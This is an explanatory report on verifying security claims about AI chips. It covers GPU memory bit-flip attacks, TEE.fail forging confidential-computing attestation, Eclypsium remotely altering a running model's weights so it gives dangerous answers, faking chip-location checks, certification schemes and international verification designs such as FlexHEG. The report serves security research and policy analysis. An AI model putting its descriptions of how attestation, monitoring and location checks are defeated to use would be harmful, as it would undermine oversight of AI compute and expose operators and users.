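Nvidia issued a notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a research computing network, passed Nvidia's new guidance on to its members. Nvidia recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. It acknowledges that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update can't fully fix the problem. According to The Next Web, the researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware.

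Several other GPUs, including the L4, the L40 and the A30, showed no bit flips under the same attack. Lin and colleagues say these GPUs may not be vulnerable, or that inducing flips in them may require a more sophisticated attack. The second possibility should be taken seriously because a laboratory that tested the A6000 in 2025, with ECC on and the best attack then known, would have passed it.

These results don't show that the chips used to train the largest models are vulnerable. None of the Toronto studies flipped a bit in Nvidia's H100 or its successors, which use other types of memory. Nvidia's confidential computing would also have prevented the original attack on another customer's model, because it gives each customer a whole GPU.

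### Breaking confidential computing for under $1,000

Confidential computing lets a customer control their data while a cloud company runs the chip and the chip's maker secures it (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). On an AI server, the customer usually depends on two chipmakers, because the program runs partly on an Intel or AMD processor and partly on Nvidia GPUs.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack on the processor's half. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that sits between a server's memory and the motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

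The researchers used a device attached to the memory to extract a key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. The processor was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that a program is running under protection. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected program on a recent AMD processor. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it doesn't protect against a device attached to the memory itself.

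Researchers ran AI workloads with no protection while passing the check for Nvidia's confidential computing. They did this without breaking the GPU, by presenting a genuine attestation report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it were their own. The customer seems to have relied on the processor's report to show which machine the GPU was in, and the researchers could forge that report.

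The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory. If *k* is the secret key, *a* the address and *d* the data, the processor stores

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *d*)

Writing the same data to the same address always gives the same *c*. An observer can't decrypt *c* directly but can see when a value repeats, and this was enough to work out the keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, to the same cause. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks by mixing a value that changed with every write into the encryption. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up for servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

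Whether this refuted the vendors' claims depends on the claim, because their technical documents are narrower than their public promises. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all promised that data would stay secret even if an attacker controlled the server's operating system, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Nvidia advertises an architecture that "eliminates implicit trust in the underlying host infrastructure", which a customer could easily take to cover the people who own the host. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both repeat that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Nvidia's feature excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, although that word poorly describes an attack carried out with tweezers and second-hand parts.

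The attack therefore disproved what many customers believed but largely did not contradict the vendors' written claims. Some blockchain services, for example, let any machine in the world join if it could present a valid attestation report. One of them was Secret, and the researchers obtained the master key that protected its whole network's data.

No vendor has fixed the processors. AMD plans no mitigation, and Intel has indicated that an update can't change the encryption circuit in existing chips. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for new hardware is not realistic as of 2026. Some services now check that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. These checks don't help when the data centre's owner is the suspect, as when verifying that the owner is keeping to a usage limit.

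Some attacks on AMD's chips need only software, so AMD can't dismiss them as physical attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one in which researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The chip derives the keys that sign its attestation reports from this secret. The researchers combined a flaw in firmware decryption with a flaw in the circuit that controls access to the chip's fuses. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists another software attack, which Google found in 2025. AMD used an insecure hash function when checking signatures on microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, so an attacker could load a malicious version.

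### Changing a model from the server beneath it

On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a study of attacks on the machines that run AI models. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's website, Nvidia took part in the demonstration.

Eclypsium remotely changed a running model's weights. In one demonstration, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). It also said the problem was not specific to Nvidia's products. Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of attack, but two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings.

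*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the attacker tampers with the firmware and software of the computer that runs the model. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. The headline of CNN's report, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), is less exact and could suggest a fault in the AI chip. A GPU without any flaw would process Eclypsium's altered weights just as correctly as the originals, whereas the Toronto attacks start from weak memory cells on the graphics card.

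Nvidia told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route, 何 writes. If so, a server's safety depends on whether its operator has switched those protections on. Operators sometimes leave protections off, as some cloud companies did when they rented out GPUs with ECC disabled. Badash and colleagues' recomputation method could help an auditor detect altered weights.

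### Would checking the design have found these flaws?

Design tools are good at finding flaws like the one in AMD's fuse circuit. A verifier with the RTL could formally state the property that no software can read the root secret, and the fuse controller is probably small enough for a solver to prove or disprove it. A solver would not catch the insecure hash function, because the circuit computes the hash exactly as specified. A cryptographer would have to read the specification to find that flaw.

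The weak memory encryption would have been even easier to find. An engineer could write the same value to the same address twice in simulation and see that the encrypted output was identical. Intel's engineers hardly needed this test, because they had deliberately chosen the method to protect more memory. The design would still have passed a check against the vendors' own claims, because those claims exclude attackers with physical access to the memory connection. A verifier has to question that exclusion before running any tool.

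ECC on the A6000 would also pass a design check, and should, because it corrects every single bit flip and detects every double flip in a word. GPUThor doesn't disprove that. The mistake was to assume that three flips would almost never land in one word, which is reasonable only for random faults.

Ordinary simulations of a GPU do not show the flips, because the RTL assumes that memory returns whatever the chip last wrote there. The flips come from charge leaking inside the memory chip, which another company usually makes. Design tools can still help to check a defence. For example, a verifier could try to prove that no row opens more than *N* times before the memory refreshes its neighbours. But *N* has to come from tests on real memory. In the first Toronto study, the weakest of the eight bits flipped after about 12,300 openings, and other chips may have weaker bits.

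GPUBreach's final step and Eclypsium's attack both relied on software outside the GPU, so no check of the GPU's RTL would have revealed them. Reviewers could have found the driver mistake behind GPUBreach's final step by reading the driver's code and assuming the GPU was hostile. For Eclypsium's attack, they would have to review the server's firmware, its operating system and every update to either.

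Most of these attacks exploited an assumption that a design check would have relied on: that memory keeps what the chip writes, that nobody tampers with the connection between the two, that the host's software can be trusted, or that the owner has switched on the protections. A verifier who proves something about a design should therefore give whoever tests the finished chip a list of the proof's assumptions.

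## Who should do the checking, and under what rules?

University researchers ran most of the attacks on finished chips and chose their own targets. A carmaker or a regulator can't wait for a research group to take an interest in a particular chip, and it may need design files that no outsider can buy. It needs an arrangement that requires the claimant to cooperate and under which somebody pays a competent laboratory to examine the chip.

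### Schemes that already work

The best-known international arrangement is Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The claimant first writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should withstand, the functions that deal with them and the assumptions behind both. Governments and customers have written templates for the security targets of common kinds of product. The claimant then pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against its security target, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

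Certificates usually carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which mainly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Buyers often misread it as a security score. From level 4 upwards, the claimant has to make the implementation available, which for a chip can mean its RTL or layout data, and the laboratory studies at least a sample. Level 7 requires mathematical proofs about a model of the design. Laboratories that evaluate smart-card chips also inspect the sites where companies design and manufacture them. About thirty countries, not including China, recognise one another's certificates, though in most cases only up to level 2.

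FIPS 140-3 is a narrower standard, used by the US and Canada for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds keys. US federal agencies may protect sensitive information only with modules that have passed. An accredited laboratory reads the source code and design documents, compares the module's encryption with known correct answers and, at the higher levels of the four-level standard, tests its physical defences. Government reviewers in both countries then check the laboratory's report. On an AI chip, validation could cover the root of trust but not the tensor cores.

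The Open Compute Project, a group in which data-centre companies share hardware designs, started a scheme called SAFE in 2023. Cloud companies had been asking the same suppliers for separate audits of the same firmware. Under SAFE, the claimant hires one reviewer from an approved list and shows it the source code. The claimant keeps the full report. The reviewer also signs a short public report containing a hash of the firmware and a summary of the remaining weaknesses. Customers can compare that hash with the one in a chip's attestation report to check whether a machine is running the reviewed firmware.

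| Scheme | Who pays | Who sees the design | What the result covers | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The claimant | The laboratory, in more depth at higher levels | One version, against the threats in the security target | A written impact analysis for small changes, a new evaluation for large ones |
| FIPS 140-3 | The claimant | The laboratory | The encryption and key handling of the listed versions | The new version has no validation until the laboratory resubmits it |
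| OCP SAFE | The claimant | The reviewer | One firmware image, identified by its hash | The new image needs its own review, which can concentrate on the changes |

The US Defense Department approaches the problem as a buyer. Its Trusted Supplier Program accredits companies instead of chips, and in early 2024 it had 82 accredited suppliers, 16 of them for chip manufacturing, according to CSIS's *Trusted Chips*. The department wants very tight control over every step of production, which is possible because it buys relatively few chips and cares less about their price than a cloud company would.

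None of these schemes would have settled the H20 dispute. Common Criteria lets the claimant list the threats, and few companies list themselves as one. FIPS 140-3 and SAFE both check the claimant's own material for mistakes, so neither would do much to find a timer that the claimant had left out of it.

### A certified chip that gave away its key

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip that protects a computer's keys, much as a root of trust does inside a GPU. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020) tested one from STMicroelectronics that held a Common Criteria certificate at level 4+, meaning its evaluation went beyond level 4 in some respects. Without access to the design, they had the chip sign messages and measured how long each signature took.

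The chip used a standard signature method. For each message it picks a fresh secret number *k*, then uses *k* and its private key *d* to compute

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*

Anyone can see *s*, *r* and *h* (a hash of the message), and *n* is a public constant, so someone who learns *k* for a single signature can solve the formula for *d*. The chip never output *k*, but it finished slightly sooner when *k* began with a run of zeros, so a fast signature revealed a few bits of *k*.

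About one number in 256 begins with eight zero bits, so 40,000 signatures would include about 156 such numbers. Each gives eight bits of information about a 256-bit key, so 32 would be enough in principle, and the rest help compensate for noise in the timing. The researchers recovered the key from fewer than 40,000 observations. On Intel's version, which runs as firmware, they needed about 1,300 observations and less than two minutes. They also stole the key of a server on a private network by timing 45,000 connections to it from another machine.

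An excluded threat doesn't explain this leak, because keeping keys secret from the computer's own software is the main job of a TPM. After TEE.fail, by contrast, the makers of confidential-computing hardware pointed to exclusions. The evaluation missed the leak, and the public certificate doesn't include the measurements that would show why. FIPS 140-3 offers limited protection against this sort of flaw. Many modules' public security policies mark the section on timing and power attacks as not applicable, because NIST had not approved any tests for it.

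Even repeated evaluations can miss a flaw. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted keys from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Exploiting it requires physical access to the chip, but the evaluations were supposed to consider attackers with that access.

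A certificate therefore records only that one laboratory found no way to break the chip's security, and it loses value as attacks improve. The advice to switch on ECC lost value in the same way. The European Union's version of Common Criteria therefore limits certificates to five years and requires companies to manage flaws found in the meantime. Information-flow checks could also reduce the number of flaws that laboratories miss. They would test directly for the leak that Moghimi and colleagues found if they were applied to the TPM's design and firmware together.

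### Checking a chip by its size

Some claims can be checked with far less access. TSMC was not supposed to be supplying Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, but in 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. The order had apparently come through another customer. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a rule for factories that make chips for other companies.

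Under the rule, a factory must presume that any logic chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip. The presumption does not apply if the designer is on an approved list, or if an approved packaging company attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

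Nobody has to count anything. The packaging company multiplies the area of each piece of silicon by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, and adds up the results:

transistor count ≈ density₁ × area₁ + density₂ × area₂ + …

At the average density of Nvidia's H100, about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors would fill about 305 square millimetres. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so a packaging company could recognise a chip like it by measuring it with calipers. The calculation uses the maximum transistor density of the process, so it tends to overstate the real count, and a dishonest designer can't lower the result by leaving parts of the silicon empty.

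Transistor count is a well-chosen property for the packaging company to report. The company already handles the silicon and does not need the RTL, and a false statement is easy to expose because anyone who obtains the chip can measure it. But a count below 30 billion does not show who will use the chip or how many the buyer will connect together. The packaging company also depends on income from the customers whose chips it measures, although it risks losing its approved status if it lies.

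In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of export limits issued in the same week of January as the packaging rule. The packaging rule was separate and stayed in force.

### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act is mostly about where chips are. The bill would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 such chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

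The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) also offers the industry the prospect of relaxing some controls and letting partner countries buy more, in return for mechanisms that make smuggling easier to detect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced that the committee had approved the bill on 26 March.

In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) then proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. That version gives the Secretary of Commerce 210 days after enactment to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finalise them. The mechanisms may differ by region and company. The text names three, and the last column below is a judgment about their weak points.

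| Accepted mechanism | What it can show | How someone might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | The chips were there when the auditors came | Bring in borrowed chips before a visit with a known date |
| Periodic attestations by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable | The company vouches for all its chips | Deceive the company, or bribe the employee who counts |
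| A "ping" between the chip and a trusted server | Something holding the chip's secret key is within a certain distance | Copy the key out of the chip |

The ping relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures the time *t* until the answer arrives. If *c* is the speed of light, then

distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

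A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server that contacted it. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out all of mainland China. Relaying the messages through a nearby computer doesn't help a smuggler, because the messages still have to travel to the real chip and back. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a congested network can delay replies from a nearby chip. A chip that never replies may be in China or in storage.

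The location check then depends on keeping the key secret. Someone who extracts it can put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and send the chip anywhere, so the ping is only as reliable as the root of trust. The bill doesn't require anyone to strengthen the root of trust. The June text does not direct the Secretary to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, and it allows checks that run in software or firmware.

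The text also does not direct the Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". American supporters can cite this clause to reassure foreign buyers. But the clause only limits what Congress is ordering. It does not expressly forbid a kill switch, and a Chinese regulator would surely notice that.

### Who would judge whether a mechanism works?

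The Secretary of Commerce would do the checking. A company may use other mechanisms if the Secretary determines that they show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, but the text does not define that phrase. The Secretary has to consult other departments, industry and outside experts, but the text does not require an independent laboratory to try to defeat a mechanism before exporters rely on it.

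The text does call for a good assessment later. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary must study how vulnerable possible mechanisms are to tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. A verifier would want those answers before the initial requirement takes effect, but as drafted, the requirement could be in force for a year before they arrive.

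The Secretary is also not neutral, because the bill makes the same official responsible for preserving American technological leadership and allows a waiver if the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice of a waiver, with a quantitative analysis. This is better than an unexplained exemption, but Congress would need its own technical advice to check the analysis.

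*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which disclaims legal expertise, identifies other weaknesses. The Act calls for "periodic" audits, which an exporter could satisfy with visits on a fixed date, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The deadline for the main requirement was originally 180 days and has since doubled. The committee's March text, as quoted by Rehman, required the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location a mechanism could not confirm. Under the June text, the rule "may" include that duty but does not have to. Without it, the government might never learn that a chip had stopped answering pings.

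The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but the estimate does not list testing the chip security mechanisms among their tasks. The Office also expects the industry's costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold for a large private-sector mandate. That estimate covers only what companies without licences would spend to supply required information. It leaves out the cost of the mechanisms because exporters already need a licence, and new licence conditions do not legally count as a mandate.

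The bill's prospects improved suddenly at the end of 2026, after a hearing at which lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Beijing had objected in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

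### Can it be done?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical details with them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

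Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but other evidence supports it. Foster had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and cites working prototypes on the H100. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for its customers that could indicate which country a chip is in. The company would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

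Both sides could be right, because they are partly arguing about different claims. Nvidia can very probably make a chip respond to a ping, but nobody has shown publicly that the responses stay reliable across hundreds of thousands of chips while well-funded smugglers try to fake them. The trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before it becomes compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reasonably calls this a Catch-22, because companies have little reason to deploy a tracking system worldwide unless they are required to.

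Congress would learn more from a trial than from another exchange of letters. Nvidia could switch on the mechanism for a few thousand chips in several countries, and an outside team could try to fake their locations. The trial would show how often chips that are in their declared locations fail the check and how much a successful fake costs. Neither side has published those figures. Even a mechanism that only the most skilled smugglers could defeat might expose a large share of 450,000 chips.

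### Choosing the rules

Most certification schemes let the claimant choose and pay its own verifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with this arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For one group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Auditors hired by the factories regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then cut their emissions.

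The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Chips are also harder to recheck than chimneys, because a second laboratory may miss the same trojan the first one missed. Even so, a chip scheme could copy most of the experiment's features. Claimants would pay into a fund, an official would assign the laboratory, and someone would occasionally send the laboratory a design with planted faults without telling it. The US rule on H200 exports already takes one step in this direction by having the laboratory pick its own samples.

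How much access inspectors get should depend on the claim, since searching for a kill switch requires far more access than testing speed. Where the RTL or the factory's records belong to other companies, the claimant could include a right to inspect them in its purchase contracts, but it would have to do so before placing the order. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors may need to run many tests throughout the design process and also examine a few randomly chosen chips afterwards.

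A laboratory also needs licences for chip-design (EDA) software. These are expensive, and their terms commonly restrict what users may publish about the tools, which could stop a laboratory from reporting that a tool had missed a fault. Governments can also cut off access. The US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China from May 2025 until early July, and a Chinese laboratory halfway through an evaluation could have lost its supplier's support for weeks. The agreement that sets up a scheme should therefore guarantee access to the tools for as long as an evaluation lasts.

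SAFE's short report is a sensible model for what to publish, and a scheme for AI chips could add the exact properties proved and the assumptions behind each proof. The scheme could withhold details of an unrepaired flaw for a fixed period. Failed evaluations are a harder problem. Certification bodies publish certificates but not failures, so a buyer can't tell whether a chip failed or was never submitted, and a claimant can quietly try another laboratory. Medical researchers responded to a similar problem, unpublished drug trials, by registering trials before they started. A chip scheme could likewise register each evaluation before it starts.

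Firmware updates create a conflict between security and certification. Under FIPS 140-3, an agency may have to choose between validated firmware with a known vulnerability and patched firmware that has not been validated. A verifier can check updates faster by keeping its tests and proofs and rerunning them on each update, which may take hours instead of months if the update is small. For urgent repairs, a scheme could let the new firmware run for a month while the verifier completes its review. But a claimant could use this exception to install a kill switch, so a customer who distrusts the claimant should be able to refuse updates until the verifier has finished.

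The rules should also cover *liability* for flaws that an evaluation misses. Common Criteria certificates state that they give "no warranty of the IT product". In another industry, however, a French appeal court in 2021 held TÜV Rheinland negligent over its certification of a company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Given what experienced laboratories missed in the Infineon chips, a laboratory that had to pay for every missed flaw would refuse to examine AI chips. It seems fairer to hold the laboratory responsible for tests that it skipped or misreported, and the claimant responsible for files that did not match the chip. A cryptographic commitment to the files, made before the evaluation, would help a court decide which of them was at fault.

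### A neutral authority, or better use of existing rules?

Ilhan and colleagues propose having neutral third-party authorities do the checking. They see the industry's secrecy as a main obstacle, and hope that a neutral body and ways to share factory data privately could together overcome it. TSMC is unlikely to admit inspectors from every customer and government, but it might admit one neutral team acting for all of them. Liu and colleagues want to avoid trusted third parties altogether, but their system, BlindMarket, can handle only small circuits so far.

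CSIS objects to "trusted chips", the goal that often lies behind such proposals. It argues that the term means different things to different people, including enforcement of export limits, protection from sabotage and less dependence on China, and that using one label for all these problems will distract governments from solving any of them. It wants policymakers to agree on specific objectives and to ask which chips and systems a policy covers, what counts as success and whether anyone will pay. It suggests that a trade measure might succeed at 80 percent and that an export agency might accept 95 percent compliance, while defence systems could need more.

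That is a strong argument against a general seal of trust, as the Chip Security Act illustrates. A buyer might think that a chip with a "chip security mechanism" is hard to hack, when the mechanism shows only that the chip has not been diverted. The argument is much weaker against an authority that certifies named properties, because naming a property means deciding what the policy is for.

CSIS points out that only about 20 to 30 percent of the semiconductor market can support on-chip security features, since a simple sensor has no computing power to run them, and that giving every chip a tamper-proof identity would usually cost too much. These cost concerns apply less to AI chips than to most others, because AI chips are expensive and already contain a root of trust. If a million AI chips sold a year at $30,000 each, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $30 million annually, far more than the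 Budget Office expects the Bureau to spend on the Chip Security Act.

The industry has better grounds to worry about delay and secrecy. A thorough evaluation can take many months, and Nvidia introduces new data-centre chips about once a year, so a certificate could arrive just as customers move on to the next model. The authority would therefore have to start work while the chip was still being designed. It would also be an obvious target for spies if it stored the designs of several rival companies, but its inspectors could avoid the need to store them by working in each claimant's secure room.

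Neutrality may be the hardest requirement for a checking authority to meet. Few people know how to examine an advanced chip, and most of them have worked for the companies they would inspect. The authority would also depend on those companies for access and on one or more governments for its legal powers. Public funding wouldn't remove these ties, and rival states would each want a say in who runs the authority.

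A new authority could start with the narrower job of testing chip location tracking under the Chip Security Act. Nvidia would rather not build the tracking system, and the Commerce Department would be judging its own policy. A laboratory that neither of them controls could run the trial, pay people to try to fake the location results, and publish how many succeeded.

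## Could rival states rely on such checks?

If the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, each government would make claims about its own data centres and verify the other's. In most of the cases so far, the verifier could trust somebody. A bank that distrusts its cloud company can trust the chipmaker, and a carmaker that distrusts the chipmaker can hire a laboratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder case, in which the chip's designer, the factory, the cloud company and the users all help their government to deceive the verifier. Several of the security experts interviewed for the paper said this differed from the threats they usually plan for.

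Each side's fears depend partly on who made the chips. If American inspectors visited a Chinese data centre full of Nvidia chips, they could ask Nvidia how the chips worked, but the Chinese operator would worry about hidden American access. If the chips were Huawei's, the Americans would worry about false reports. In both cases the host would also fear that the inspectors had come to steal its models or military secrets.

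### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear-weapon states have struggled with this combination of fears since the early 1990s. Before a country gets credit for dismantling a warhead, an inspector wants to confirm that the object in the container is one. Warheads give off gamma rays, but measuring the rays in full would reveal design secrets. Engineers have therefore tried to build an "information barrier", a device that measures the radiation, keeps the data inside and displays only pass or fail.

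Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why this is hard. The host must be confident that the measuring device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be confident that the host has not rigged it to show a pass. To check this, the inspector may want to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then it has handled the host's secrets. After almost thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both sides. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics; one earlier American prototype, for example, ran on Windows XP.

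They built their own prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, and its 6502 processor, which dates from the 1970s. The device first records the radiation from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It then counts 262,144 gamma rays from the object under inspection, sorts them into twelve energy bands and computes

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

where *M*ᵢ is the count in band *i* and *T*ᵢ is the count for the genuine warhead. A small total means that the two match, and the states would negotiate how small it has to be. A measurement takes two to three minutes.

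Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such an old processor. First, the 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, enthusiasts have mapped them all, and the chip is so slow that it would have very little capacity to run hidden software. Second, it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a backdoor to defeat an inspection device that nobody would design for another forty years. The second reason applies only to old chips, because a company still makes the 6502 and someone could alter a new one. The prototype also needs two modern circuit boards to connect the computer to the radiation detector, and both sides would have to check those too.

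Other researchers avoid trusted electronics altogether. Philippe and d’Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, made passive sensors, arguing that people can manipulate hardware even below the transistor level. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, propose a measurement that physically scrambles the secret information before any detector records it. In their simulations, the method exposed fake warheads without revealing the composition or shape of real ones.

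A 6502 could not keep up with an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, which has as many transistors as 19 million 6502s. But states might copy the underlying idea of making the part that both sides have to trust as small and simple as possible.

### Six obstacles on the chip itself

The obvious alternative is to use the security features AI chips already have. A chip that can sign a report on its own software could in principle also sign a record of which model it trained. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and found six obstacles to relying on such features.

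| Obstacle | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|
| The track record is mixed | Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust products. Apple has done better, and recent iPhones are much harder to break into than older ones. |
| Security practices are weak | Experts said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia said it had no programme that paid people for finding flaws. |
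| Security costs speed | One hardware expert said it was "very difficult" to convince companies to give up performance for security. |
| The verifier may distrust the supply chain | A rival state's companies may have designed or made the chip. |
| The verifier may distrust the surroundings | The claimant controls the building, the network and the other computers in it. |
| Repairs are difficult | Nobody can patch a flaw in the circuits. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. |

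The first two rows are the weakest evidence, because a company that searches harder also finds more flaws and can improve its habits. Baker and colleagues regard the problems in the other four rows as inherent. Later attacks support those four rows. TEE.fail exploited a security trade-off and physical access to the server, and GPUThor exploited a flaw that no update can fully fix.

Baker and colleagues conclude that, without a major effort, the chips' own security features will probably have flaws that nobody can repair. They therefore want six layers of checks, each able to detect a violation without the others. The layers are the on-chip features, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each has a different weakness. For example, the network recorders and sensors can be added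 to chips already in use but need more research. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology but depend on somebody being willing to talk.

If the layers miss a violation with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*₆, and they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄ × *q*₅ × *q*₆

Six layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss only 1 in 64 if they failed independently. The real share would be higher, because some layers would fail together. A government that confined a secret project to a few loyal people would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. The traffic recorders and power sensors would both fail if the verifier analysed their data on the same compromised computer.

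### A guard beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, known as FlexHEG, that places a second, much simpler processor between each AI chip and its outside connections. This "guarantee processor" can read everything that goes into or out of the AI chip. Both sit in a sealed enclosure. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processors in a data centre could pool their records and sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount.

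*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the strongest version, in which the guarantee processor replaces the card that connects the AI chip to the network. The verifier then doesn't have to trust what happens inside the chip.

Rivals would still have to trust the guarantee processor. Its design would be open, so both could run simulations and proofs on the RTL, and it would be far smaller than an AI chip. But experts can miss a subtle weakness in a public design. People have long suspected that America's National Security Agency weakened a published cryptographic standard, Dual_EC_DRBG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the states could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice.

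If rival blocs can't cooperate that closely, each could make its own processor to the same specification. Every message would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie imagine the cost of the security hardware rising from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. This would make it much harder for one side to falsify a report, but either bloc could stop the other's AI chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer on purpose.

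Both sides would still have to check that the factory made the published design, for which Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers from each bloc and detailed imaging of a random sample. The enclosure is harder to check because physical defences are poorly suited to mathematical proof. The states would also have to confirm that no wire or radio link bypasses the guarantee processor.

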